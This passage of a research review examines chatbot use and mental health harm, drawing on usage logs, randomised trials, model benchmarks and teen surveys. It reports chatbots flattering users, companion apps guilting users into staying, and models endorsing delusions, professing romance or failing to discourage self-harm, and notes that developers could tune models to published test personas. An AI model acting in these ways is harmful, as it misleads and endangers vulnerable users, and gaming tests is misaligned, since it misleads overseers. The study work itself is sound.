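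Use looks even more uneven in WildChat, a public collection of conversations from a free chatbot service. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly 95% of WildChat's 2.6 million users had only one conversation, while 837 users, about 0.03%, had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. A random sample of 300 of those 837 averaged 418 conversations each. At that rate, the 837 probably had around 7% of all conversations.

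WildChat is a poor guide to ordinary chatbot use. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) point out that it identifies people only by IP address, so someone whose address changes may appear as several users, and people on a shared network may appear as one. Much of the later traffic also seems to come from automated scripts, and the service attracted an unusually large number of expert users.

Hicke and Tomlinson studied about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months in 2024. They deliberately included many heavy users, so the sample can't be used to estimate how rare they are. In the wider Copilot data, most people used the chatbot on only a few days, while a small number used it far more. These heavy users tended to give it more complex and more professional tasks.

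Heavy use of a general assistant is often a sign of work rather than distress. People who come to harm can also be extreme users. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes some who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots within months. But a list of the heaviest users would also include many programmers and office workers.

Hicke and Tomlinson also found that people's habits changed very little. Those who became heavy users already behaved differently in their early conversations. This makes it less likely that ordinary users commonly develop very different habits, at least within six months. But the study measured broad features such as topic and message length, so it could easily have missed a few people who were becoming delusional.

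The use of chatbots for company seems widespread and uneven. Karnam and colleagues collected the histories of 300 ChatGPT users, all with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. They used a language model to classify whether the user treated ChatGPT as an assistant, an adviser or a companion in each exchange. By mid-2025, nearly 70% of participants treated it as a companion at least once a month.

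Companionship made up 14.2% of all exchanges over the whole study, but for the average participant it was only 5.7% in May 2024 and 9.1% by mid-2025. The most likely reason is that heavier ChatGPT users, who contribute more to the overall total, also devoted a larger share of their exchanges to companionship. This is only a rough indication, because the figures cover different periods and the model's labels matched human ones only 72% of the time. Role-play was the most common topic in companion exchanges, ahead of mental health, so many of them may have been entertainment.

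### Are the vulnerable users the heavy users?

Sehgal and colleagues also gave their participants a standard questionnaire about symptoms of depression over the previous two weeks. Of the 766 people, 195 scored 10 or more, the usual threshold for at least moderate symptoms. They had no more conversations than the others (a median of 101, against 106), but they talked about different things and more often at night:

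| Average share of a person's conversations | Score below 10 | Score of 10 or more |
|---|---|---|
| About mental health | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Showing loneliness or isolation | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| Showing sustained self-blame or hopelessness | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. | 9.7% | 14.2% |

These figures suggest that signs of distress were only moderately concentrated. The people with more symptoms made up a quarter of the sample. Since people in both groups had similar numbers of conversations, that quarter would account for about 39% of the conversations about mental health and about half of those that showed self-blame or hopelessness. A company that monitored only this group would miss the other half of those conversations.

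The true concentration could be higher, because many of the histories go back more than a year and some people with low scores may have been depressed earlier. But when Sehgal and colleagues looked only at the 90 days before the survey, the mental health shares were 3.2% and 6.5%, which would raise the estimate only from 39% to about 41%. A depression questionnaire is also a poor measure of psychosis or mania, which may be much more concentrated.

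ChatGPT seemed to respond fairly similarly to people with more symptoms and people with fewer. It recommended professional help in 16.9% of relevant exchanges with the first group and 16.0% with the second. It appeared slightly more likely to agree uncritically with people who had more symptoms, but the difference was no longer clear after the researchers adjusted for topic, model and other factors. People with more symptoms may still face more risk because they more often have conversations in which a bad reply could do damage.

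Among people who had used ChatGPT for at least six months, those with more symptoms also had more months in which mental health took up over 5% of their conversations. Someone who asks for reassurance every month may seem unremarkable in each conversation, and the pattern is visible only in their full history.

*Beyond Her*, a paper on role-play companions, provides the most direct evidence against concentration. The healthy group accounted for the largest share of flagged exchanges, while the vulnerable groups had lower rates overall. The vulnerable groups' flagged exchanges came at less predictable points, and the companions did not reliably deflect prompts about self-harm. A count of flags treats an exchange about self-harm the same as a much less dangerous one, so the healthy group could have more flags and still suffer less harm.

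### Deaths, diagnoses and people who leave

None of these studies could show whether anyone died, went to hospital or received a diagnosis. If a user dies, the account becomes inactive, just as it does when someone loses interest or switches to another chatbot. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella note that drugs are monitored for harm after approval, but that there is no comparable system for chatbots' health advice.

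People who stop using a chatbot drop out of the data. Phang and colleagues could estimate trends only for people with at least 14 days of use. Karnam and colleagues required 90 days of activity, and Sehgal and colleagues excluded people who used ChatGPT less than once a week. Someone who became manic after ten days of intense use and was hospitalized might appear in none of these analyses. Donors also have to be alive and well enough to fill in a survey. If the people who come to the most harm are the least likely to stay or take part, the data will make users look healthier, and harm less concentrated, than they are.

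To fill this gap, a company could ask users for permission to link their accounts to hospital and death records. It would need far more people than OpenAI followed. If 6,000 users each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious harm in a year, the expected number of cases in three months would be 0.15. Even at a yearly risk of 1 in 100, there would be only about 15 cases, too few for researchers to learn much about which users were most at risk.

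## What experiments on people and on models show

Researchers can test whether a chatbot makes people's problems worse by deciding at random who gets which chatbot. The groups then differ only by chance at the start, so the chatbot probably caused any large difference at the end. Researchers can't learn this from chat logs, because people whose problems were already getting worse may use a chatbot differently. They also test the models directly, by sending them messages from real or invented people in trouble and grading the replies.

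### The OpenAI and MIT trial

The second half of Phang and colleagues' study of ChatGPT's voice users was a randomised trial that OpenAI ran with the MIT Media Lab. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports it in full. The researchers recruited 2,539 people online and asked them to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The 981 who completed the study received $100 each.

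The researchers randomly assigned each participant a version of ChatGPT and a type of conversation. The three versions were text only, a neutral and professional voice, and a more expressive and engaging voice. Some participants could talk about anything, some got a daily personal prompt, such as what they were most grateful for, and some got a daily impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped modern technology. This made nine groups, each with about 109 people at the end of the study.

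Questionnaires measured loneliness, socialising with family and friends, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that damages other parts of life. On average, loneliness and socialising both fell very slightly over the month (a regression coefficient of −0.02 for each). Every group used a chatbot, so the holidays or the time of year could explain these changes.

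Average dependence and problematic use were low, at 1.45 and 1.20 on scales that start at 1. However, the researchers first measured both after a week of use, so they would have counted any dependence that developed in the first few days as part of a participant's starting level.

Among people with the same daily use, those who used either voice ended up less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than those who used text. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended ones. The advantage of voice faded with longer use, and at high levels of use, people with the neutral voice socialised less and reported more problematic use than people with text.

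These comparisons are less reliable than they look, because the version of ChatGPT also affected how much people used it. Participants averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging one. Six minutes a day was ordinary with the engaging voice, but a text user who spent that long was keener than most of the text group. Comparing these two users could make text look worse than it is. Comparing the groups as assigned, regardless of use, would avoid this problem.

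### Heavy use in the trial

Phang and colleagues also divided participants into tenths by total time spent on ChatGPT. People in the highest tenths socialised less by the end of the study, and their dependence and problematic use increased. This fits the idea that harm falls mainly on heavy users.

But the researchers didn't assign how much people used ChatGPT, so this result is only a correlation. Fang and colleagues adjusted for each person's starting scores, which accounts for people who were already lonely or dependent but not for what happened during the month. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might see fewer friends and talk to ChatGPT more, without either causing the other.

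A chatbot's design can increase use. Among participants in the top tenth, the most common condition was the engaging voice with no set task. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit in which five of six companion apps used tactics such as guilt when users tried to say goodbye, which made people stay longer. To find out whether the extra time is harmful, researchers would have to ask some participants to use a chatbot for five minutes a day and others for an hour.

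Even the heaviest users in this trial did not use the chatbot very much. The top tenth was about 98 people, and the most active participant averaged 28 minutes a day. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for most of the night.

The experiment by Fang and colleagues gives somewhat better evidence on vulnerability, because the researchers could check whether the randomly assigned versions worked differently for people with different starting scores. Among people who began more dependent, those given the engaging voice ended up less dependent than those given text. Personal conversations also seemed to reduce dependence in this group. But people who already socialised little socialised even less after personal conversations, and impersonal tasks seemed to make existing problematic use worse. The researchers tested many combinations, so some of these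 results may be due to chance. Still, the results don't support the simple view that a warmer chatbot is worse for vulnerable people.

### What dropout may hide

More than 60% of the people recruited for the trial did not complete it. Many may have got bored or missed too many days. But if 1% of the recruits had reacted badly and left, those 25 people would not appear in the results.

Longer studies have the same problem. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, but only 439 answered a second survey about a year later, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. Those who kept using a chatbot for companionship tended to have lower well-being, apparently because they spent less time with other people. The study was not randomised, so the cause is uncertain.

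The researchers used a standard method, the Heckman correction, to account for the 743 people who did not return. It models who returns and uses that model to adjust the results for those who did. The adjustment is only as accurate as the model, and a first survey can't record a crisis that began six months later.

### A flattering chatbot and an ordinary quarrel

Sycophancy is easier to study, because it can change people's minds in one sitting. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute where an online crowd had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Half the chatbots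 were sycophantic, to about the same degree as leading commercial models.

After the live chats, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. They were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. In all three experiments, people trusted the sycophantic replies more and were keener to use that chatbot again.

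Because the assignment was random, we can be confident that sycophancy caused the difference. But we can't be sure how much of the difference came from the flattery, because the other chatbot did not take the user's side and may have talked some people out of their original view.

Cheng and colleagues also found stronger effects among people who liked AI or thought the adviser was objective, but the effects persisted after adjustment for demographics, personality and familiarity with AI. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) concluded that anyone can be susceptible, not just vulnerable groups.

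This is good evidence that mild harm from sycophancy is widespread, but weaker evidence that everyone is equally affected. An average shift of one point could mean that everyone moved by one point, or that a third of people moved by three and the rest didn't move at all. The second pattern would have shown up only if that third shared a measured trait, and demographics and personality are poor proxies for a history of psychosis.

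Even if sycophancy affects everyone equally, severe harm can be concentrated in a small share of users. Suppose that people's tendency towards false beliefs follows a bell curve, and that the 0.13% of people more than 3 standard deviations above the average become delusional. If a chatbot moves everyone up by 0.2 standard deviations, the delusional share nearly doubles, to 0.26%. All of the new cases are people who were already close to the threshold.

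### Three weeks with a companion

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for 21 days. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* summarises what appears to be the same trial, with 183 participants. Overall, the companion had no effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with other people. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

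With about 92 people in each group, a simple comparison in this trial would reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations (a moderate effect) or more. So Replika probably didn't make the typical participant much lonelier in three weeks, but it could have made everyone slightly lonelier, or a few people much lonelier, without the trial detecting it.

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which conversational agents reduced symptoms of depression and distress. But an average benefit, like a low average risk, can hide serious harm to a few people.

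### Why trials miss rare harm

Researchers usually avoid the people and topics most likely to produce serious harm. Cheng and colleagues chose relatively low-stakes conflicts to limit distress. Researchers in the Replika trial asked participants not to tell the chatbot anything sensitive. It would be hard to justify assigning a suicidal person to a chatbot that agrees with everything they say. Someone in a manic episode is also unlikely to complete a month of daily tasks and questionnaires.

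The other obstacle is the number of participants. Even if none of the 981 people who completed the OpenAI and MIT trial had a psychiatric crisis, that result would be compatible with a rate of up to about 1 in 330 over four weeks. This limit comes from what statisticians call the rule of three. If each person's risk is p, the chance of seeing no cases among n people falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which is 0.3% for 981 people. Among 800 million users, 0.3% would be 2.4 million people.

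Showing that a chatbot causes such crises is harder still, because some would happen anyway. Suppose that 1 person in 10,000 has a crisis in a year, and that using a certain chatbot doubles the risk. A trial would need about 235,000 people with the chatbot and 235,000 without it, followed for a year, to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual standard of statistical significance.

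If the trial enrolled only people whose risk was already 1 in 100, it would need about 2,300 in each group. Enrolling these people would make the trial feasible, but they are also the people researchers have the strongest reasons to leave out. One way around this is to test something that should help. A company could randomly give half of its at-risk users a version with better safeguards and compare how the two halves fare.

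### Testing models on people in trouble

Tests on models avoid these ethical problems, since no one in distress has to read the replies. The simplest tests use single messages. For *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025) sent 2,046 messages that suggested a mental health crisis to five models, including GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 nano. Several responded fairly reliably when the crisis was explicit, but all handled indirect or ambiguous signs poorly. Many people in danger don't state it plainly.

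*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model to play the user, because a single message can't show how a chatbot behaves as a conversation develops. The second model follows one of 100 personas that clinicians helped to design: 30 at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at no risk. The recommended test runs two conversations per persona, each with up to 30 turns. Belli and colleagues have run it on models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, which newer models have since replaced.

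Another model then judges whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it, directed the user to human help, was supportive and respected the limits of an AI. The judge answers up to 35 narrow questions, most of them yes-or-no, because this gives more consistent grades than asking for an overall impression. It agreed with clinicians as much as they agreed with each other, scoring at least 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

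The simulated users are probably less realistic than the grades. Early versions wrote several grammatical paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. Belli and colleagues then told them to leave if they weren't getting anything useful, and many ended the conversation in apparent frustration. Some of the real people who come to harm instead keep talking for weeks. Each test conversation also starts with no memory of earlier ones.

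In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues started from 18 reported cases of serious harm, such as suicide, psychosis and anorexia. They used GPT-5 to turn these cases into 2,160 scenarios with users of different ages, sexes and incomes, then tested four models on them, including GPT-5. A smaller model judged that 37% of the rated replies made further harm more likely and 53% made it less likely.

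The user's messages in these scenarios followed stages of gradual decline taken from clinical research. Because the decline was part of the design, it can't be evidence that the chatbot caused it. The judge saw a description of the scenario but not the earlier conversation, so it may have misread replies that depended on that conversation.

### Replaying real conversations

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) selected 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages from the conversations of 18 people who reported delusions or other psychological harm linked to chatbots. For each user message, they gave a model the real conversation up to that point and asked it to reply. Another model checked the reply for 16 kinds of behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to love the user.

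The table shows how often the original chatbots and some of the tested models produced two groups of these behaviours:

| Model | Delusion-linked replies | Replies that facilitated harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 86.2% | 11.7% |
| Grok 4.20 (non-reasoning) | 70.0% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4o | 50.3% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | under 1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.2% | 0.0% |

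When Moore and colleagues ran both models on the same excerpts, 50% of GPT-4o's replies were delusion-linked, compared with 16% of GPT-5.4's, a large improvement. The rate was 86% among the original replies, most of which GPT-4o wrote, but the 50% rate is a fairer baseline because the researchers chose the excerpts for their bad replies. A model's second attempt at the same message will often be better than an attempt chosen for being bad.

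Moore and colleagues suggest another possible reason for the gap. ChatGPT may have had instructions or memories from other conversations that the test left out. If so, the test makes models look safer than they are in real use.

Newer and larger models were not always better. Claude Opus 4.7 showed relational behaviours, such as expressing romantic feelings, in 27% of replies, compared with 14% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A model can also do well on one measure and badly on another. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, was among the least likely to produce delusion-linked replies. But it discouraged self-harm or violence in only 5% of the replies where this was tested, compared with 63% for GPT-5.4.

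The most important result for heavy users is that chatbots responded worse in longer conversations. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages to the excerpts, the rate at which chatbots failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30% to 41%. Adding 100 messages raised the rate of delusion-linked replies by about four percentage points, even after they adjusted for how often the chatbot had already given such replies.

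This is experimental evidence that exposure to a chatbot can make each reply riskier, in which case a heavy user would receive more replies and worse ones. But the experiment added messages from conversations that had already gone wrong, so a programmer with 350 earlier messages about code might not see this effect.

The sample is also very small. Some participants contributed three excerpts and others as many as 99, so a few people's conversations heavily influence the scores. The judge's verdicts matched human ones about 78% of the time.

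### Simulated tests and 20,000 real conversations

Stamatis and colleagues compared published tests with real use of Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. On one test of 30 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, Ash gave harmful replies 6.2% of the time, compared with 18% to 52% for six general-purpose models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Nearly all the models got almost everything right on two other tests, so those tests could no longer be used to tell them apart.

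The researchers then examined 20,000 real conversations from users who had agreed to share their data. Ash has a separate safety classifier, which shows crisis resources when it detects a risk of suicide or self-harm. A language model searched the conversations for signs of such risk and flagged 800. The classifier had caught 456 of these, and clinicians reviewed the other 344. They confirmed a risk in 80, and in all but three of those, Ash itself had given the user a crisis line or similar help.

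Those three failures give very different rates:

| Counted among | Number | Share without crisis resources |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations in the audit | 20,000 | 0.015% |
| Conversations flagged by the language model | 800 | 0.38% |
| Confirmed cases that the classifier missed | 80 | 3.75% |

The first rate is a minimum, because the language model may have missed some cases. Clinicians checked for this by reading a random sample of 600 conversations without knowing what the model or the classifier had found. Six involved suicide or self-harm, and Ash provided crisis resources in all six. Stamatis and colleagues use the rule of three to conclude that failures occur in at most about 0.5% of all conversations.

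This result offers little reassurance about users at risk, because 99% of the conversations in the sample didn't involve suicide or self-harm and so contained nothing to miss. The evidence for at-risk users is six successes out of six. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, this is compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%. A useful limit for this group would require a far larger sample.

The audit found cases that a benchmark writer would be unlikely to invent. For example, one user had a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts. The classifier missed the later coded messages, but Ash interpreted them correctly and gave the user crisis resources.

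These results don't establish that simulated tests overstate real risk. The test prompts asked for dangerous information, while the audit checked whether people at risk received crisis resources. A chatbot could give someone a hotline number and still say something harmful. The tests also used Ash without its safety classifier, and the audit covered only Ash, so nobody knows how the general-purpose models would have done with the same users.

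### From a failure rate to deployed risk

A model that fails 40% of the time on hard cases does not fail in 40% of real conversations. The two rates are connected by how common the hard cases are:

bad replies to hard cases, as a share of all messages = share of messages that are hard cases × failure rate on them

OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages showed signs of psychosis or mania. If a chatbot replied badly to 15% of such messages, those bad replies would be 0.0015% of all replies, or 37,500 a day at a volume of 2.5 billion messages a day.

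The calculation depends on how closely the test matches real use, and the result could be too high or too low. Moore and colleagues chose excerpts in which a chatbot had behaved badly, so ordinary messages from people with delusions may be easier to handle. But short tests without memory may be too easy. Belli and colleagues also warn that developers could train their models to do well on the 100 published personas, which would raise the models' scores more than it would improve the products.

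High failure rates in these tests also don't prove that vulnerable people get worse replies than others, because nearly all of the test users are vulnerable. Researchers could test this by sending the same question with and without signs of illness earlier in the conversation and comparing the replies. A separate comparison would keep the reply the same and change the person, as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella did when they rescored ChatGPT's health advice using facts about each user.

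Even a perfect test of replies would not measure how often a bad reply leads to harm. With 37,500 bad replies a day, a one-in-a-hundred chance of harm would mean 375 people harmed a day, and a one-in-a-million chance would mean about 14 a year. No experiment described here measures that chance, and it is probably much higher for some people than for others.

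## What surveys of teenagers, heavy users and people in distress show

Surveys can record what chat logs and model tests leave out, such as a person's age, mood, friendships and reasons for using a chatbot. This means they can show whether young, lonely or ill people use chatbots more than others. They are weaker evidence of harm because most collect answers from each person only once.

### How many young people use chatbots for support

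Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, worked with academic partners on two of the strongest surveys. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) reports that 13.1% of 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21, surveyed in early 2025, had ever sought "advice or help" from generative AI when feeling sad, angry or nervous. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) found a share of 19.2% when 1,009 people of the same ages were asked a similar question in November 2025. Both surveys used panels that recruit households at random, so their samples should resemble the population better than volunteers would. However, only 50% of the young people contacted for the first survey and 58% for the second responded.

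The share of all respondents who sought such advice at least monthly hardly changed, from 8.6% in the first survey to 8.2% in the second. Among those who sought it at all, the share doing so at least monthly fell from 65.5% to 42.8%, so the growth was among people who did so less often than monthly. Some of the growth may also come from the wording, because the second question added feeling stressed and asked about chatbots instead of generative AI. Only 1.1% of respondents asked for advice daily or almost daily, about 11 people in a sample of this size.

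The Youth Endowment Fund, a charity that works to prevent youth violence, surveyed nearly 11,000 people aged 13 to 17 in England and Wales. It found that 25% had used AI chatbots for mental health support in the past year (*One in four teens turn to AI chatbots for mental health support*).

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that studies children's use of media, reports much higher numbers. In its *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), 72% of 1,060 teenagers had used AI companions, and 52% used them at least a few times a month. Its *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) covers 1,204 children aged 9 to 17. Of those who used AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it.

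| Survey | Ages | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McBain and colleagues, early 2025 | 12–21 | Ever sought advice or help from generative AI when sad, angry or nervous | 13.1% |
| McBain and colleagues, November 2025 | 12–21 | Ever asked a chatbot for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
| Youth Endowment Fund, 2025 | 13–17 | Used a chatbot for mental health support in the past year | 25% |
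| Common Sense Media, March 2026 | 9–17 | Ever discussed feelings or personal problems with AI (AI users only) | 37% |
| Common Sense Media, spring 2025 | 13–17 | Ever used an AI companion | 72% |

These figures differ mainly because they count different things. The survey behind the 72% figure defined companions as any digital character that someone can talk to at will, including ChatGPT when used that way, and its examples included role-play with characters from games and shows. A teenager who had role-played with a film character once would count, although Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) describes the 72% as using AI "for companionship". Only about a third of teenagers used companions for social or relational purposes, according to EMARKETER's *One-Third of Teens Use AI Companions for Social or Relational Purposes* (2025). Robb, one of the survey's authors,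 told Education Week (2025) that some teenagers may also have confused companions with general chatbots, despite the definition.

The 37% is a share of AI users. Since 86% of the children used AI, it equals about 32% of all the children surveyed. That is still well above RAND's 19%, probably because children can talk about a personal problem without thinking of it as seeking mental health advice. The gap is proportionally wider for frequent use. About 11% of all children in the Common Sense survey discussed feelings or problems with AI at least weekly, while about 3% of RAND's respondents sought mental health advice that often. The figures range from 3% to 72%, so emotional use can be made to look rare or common depending on which one is cited.

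### Are the users the distressed ones?

Young people in distress are more likely than others to use chatbots for support, but many others do too. In RAND's second survey, the 21% of respondents who had recently spoken to a doctor about their mental health made up about 30% of those who had asked a chatbot for advice. Among AI users in the 2026 Common Sense survey, 45% of those who felt lonely at least sometimes had discussed their feelings with AI, compared with 31% of the rest. These percentages imply that lonely children were about 43% of AI users and about half of those who had such discussions.

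Preferring a chatbot to people is more concentrated among lonely and unhappy children. Only 5% of children said they would talk to a chatbot first about their feelings, but the figure was 14% among those who often felt lonely and 3% among those who seldom or never did. It was 16% among children who rated their happiness at 6 or lower out of 10, eight times the 2% among those who rated it at 9 or 10. Only about 60 children chose a chatbot, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but the results suggest that the stronger the sign of reliance, the more an average hides differences between children.

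A shortage of professional care may be part of the reason. In the Youth Endowment Fund's *Mental health and experiences of violence* (2025), 53% of teenagers with a diagnosed mental health condition were getting no support for it, and about half of those were on a waiting list. However, most teenagers with a diagnosed or suspected condition had talked about it to someone they trusted, usually a parent or a friend.

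### Heavy use and symptoms

In the largest survey of adults, heavy use was weakly linked to depression. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 20,847 people who had opted in to an online survey. About 10% used AI every day, and 32% of these daily users had at least moderate symptoms of depression, compared with 26% of everyone else.

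The odds of depression (the number of people who have it divided by the number who don't) were about 0.47 for daily users and 0.35 for the others, a ratio of roughly 1.3. After Perlis and colleagues adjusted for age, income and other characteristics, the ratio was 1.29.

Daily users made up 10.3% of the sample and 12.5% of the people with at least moderate symptoms, so depression at this level was barely concentrated among them. Even if AI had caused the whole gap between 26% and 32%, it would account for about 130 of the 5,485 cases. People who used AI several times a day scored no worse than those who used it once a day. But "several times a day" covers both an office worker and someone who talks to a chatbot all night, so the survey may have missed a steeper rise in symptoms among the heaviest users.

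Perlis and colleagues found that daily use was associated with higher odds of depression at ages 25 to 44 (odds ratio 1.32) and 45 to 64 (1.54), but found no significant link at 18 to 24 or over 65. In their abstract they describe the link as strongest "among younger users", which doesn't match these results. The survey included only 214 daily users aged 18 to 24, so it could easily have missed a modest link in that group.

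The link with signs of psychosis is stronger. Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, surveyed 952 Americans aged 18 to 25 on a crowdsourcing site. They used a questionnaire about unusual experiences, such as odd beliefs, and the distress these cause. The 28% with high scores were no more likely than others to have tried generative AI. But among those who had tried it, 22% of high scorers used it several times a day, compared with 10% of the rest (odds ratio 2.56). As a result, high scorers made up 47% of the heaviest users, though they were only 28% of all users.

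Still, 78% of the high scorers used it less often than that, and most people with a high score will never develop a psychotic disorder. Between 13% and 31% of the high scorers agreed with each statement about delusion-like experiences with AI, such as using it in ways that reinforced paranoid or grandiose beliefs. People prone to unusual beliefs would probably report more of them about any technology, so these answers don't show that the chatbot strengthened the beliefs.

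The purpose of use may matter more than the amount. Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026) conclude in their review, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, that the links with poor mental health are strongest when people use AI for social or emotional needs. Perlis and colleagues likewise found a link for personal use but not for work or school. But in *Beyond Frequency*, a study of Chinese university students, using AI for companionship had a weaker link with depressive symptoms (a coefficient of 0.039) than using it for writing help (0.060) or programming (0.057). All three links are tiny, and overall frequency of use had no link with symptoms. The pattern probably reflects students under pressure using AI for whatever is troubling them, rather than programming help causing more depression than companionship does.

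### Which comes first

These correlations may arise because chatbot use worsens symptoms, because symptoms lead people to use chatbots, or because something else causes both. More than one of these explanations can apply to the same person.

Violence is a plausible third factor behind both distress and chatbot use. According to The Independent's *Staggering number of teens using chatbots for mental health support*, 38% of teenage victims of serious violence in the Youth Endowment Fund's survey had used chatbots for support, as had 44% of perpetrators, compared with 25% of all teenagers. Both groups also have much more reason to be distressed. Abuse at home could have a similar effect. In *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*, adolescents who reported more emotional abuse were both more anxious and more dependent on AI. Without data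 on abuse, researchers could easily conclude that AI use caused the anxiety, or the reverse.

Surveys that return to the same people can at least show which change comes first. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries every four months for a year. People who felt more emotionally isolated used chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and those who increased such use later felt more isolated. With a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more, but greater use didn't predict a loss of connection. Folk and Dunn accounted for major life events such as break-ups, but they call the analysis exploratory and urge caution.

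Other studies give more support to the idea that distress leads to use. In the panel of 3,843 Chinese adolescents, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but not the reverse. Nagata and colleagues report that the distressed teenagers in the panel turned to AI largely to escape their feelings and find connection. *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students* followed students over three surveys and found no simple path from dependence on AI to later anxiety. But its measure of dependence may partly identify students who are busy with AI-assisted coursework, so it's a poor test of emotional reliance.

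*Living with AI Companions* followed Character.AI users for a year but provides only weak evidence that chatbots do harm. How much people used chatbots at the start did not directly predict their well-being a year later. The link was indirect, through how much they used chatbots at the second survey, which also measured well-being and time spent with other people. Because these were measured at the same time, it is unclear whether continued use left people lonelier or whether people who had become lonelier kept using chatbots. The indirect effect was also very small. Initial use one standard deviation above average corresponded to well-being 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later.

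Average effects could be small even if a few people are caught in a vicious circle of loneliness and chatbot use. Suppose that each unit of loneliness raises chatbot use by a units, and each unit of use raises loneliness by b units. An initial one-unit rise in loneliness then grows to a total of 1 + ab + (ab)² + …, which equals 1/(1 − ab) if ab is less than 1. If a and b are both 0.1, the total is 1.01, so the circle adds almost nothing. If both are 0.9, the total is about 5.3. A panel in which nearly everyone resembles the first case would show weak average effects, even if one person in a hundred resembled the second.

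Panel surveys also lose participants. Only 979 of Folk and Dunn's 2,149 participants completed all four surveys, according to Hedrih's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (2026). Surveys four months apart can also miss a crisis that develops in two weeks. There is clearer evidence that distress leads to chatbot use than the reverse, at least for ordinary users and common symptoms. The link between distress and heavy use remains a correlation, as does the decline among the heaviest users in the trial by Fang and colleagues.

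### Are minors more vulnerable?

Widespread use among teenagers shows that many are exposed to chatbots, but none of these surveys tests whether minors are more vulnerable than adults. That would require comparing harm among minors with harm among adults who use chatbots equally often and for similar purposes.

Young adults may be more exposed than minors. In RAND's second survey, 10% of respondents aged 12 to 14 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, compared with 19% of those aged 15 to 17 and 25% of those aged 18 to 21 (unweighted). Among the adults in Folk and Dunn's panel, whose average age was 40, 26% to 30% in each survey had recently used chatbots for social purposes, though this included asking for advice about life decisions.

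The Common Sense survey offers a hint that younger children may have more bad experiences for a given amount of use. Among children who had used chatbots, 16% of those aged 9 to 12 said that one had shown or told them something inappropriate, compared with 13% of those aged 13 to 15 and 21% of those aged 16 to 17. The youngest group used AI less often, with 17% using it daily, compared with 28% of the middle group and 30% of the oldest. But the question asked about anything that "wasn't meant for someone their age", which covers much more for a nine-year-old than for a seventeen-year-old. The answers also don't show what happened to the child afterwards.

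There are good reasons to suspect that teenagers are more vulnerable than adults. Nagata and colleagues note that the onset of mental disorders peaks at age 14.5, and that self-control is still developing in adolescence. Secrecy may add to the danger. Of the young people in RAND's second survey who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, 63% had told nobody, so a parent or doctor would have little chance to correct bad advice. These are reasons for caution, but they don't measure how much more harm an hour of use does to a fourteen-year-old than to a forty-year-old. To measure that, a company would also need to know its users' ages.

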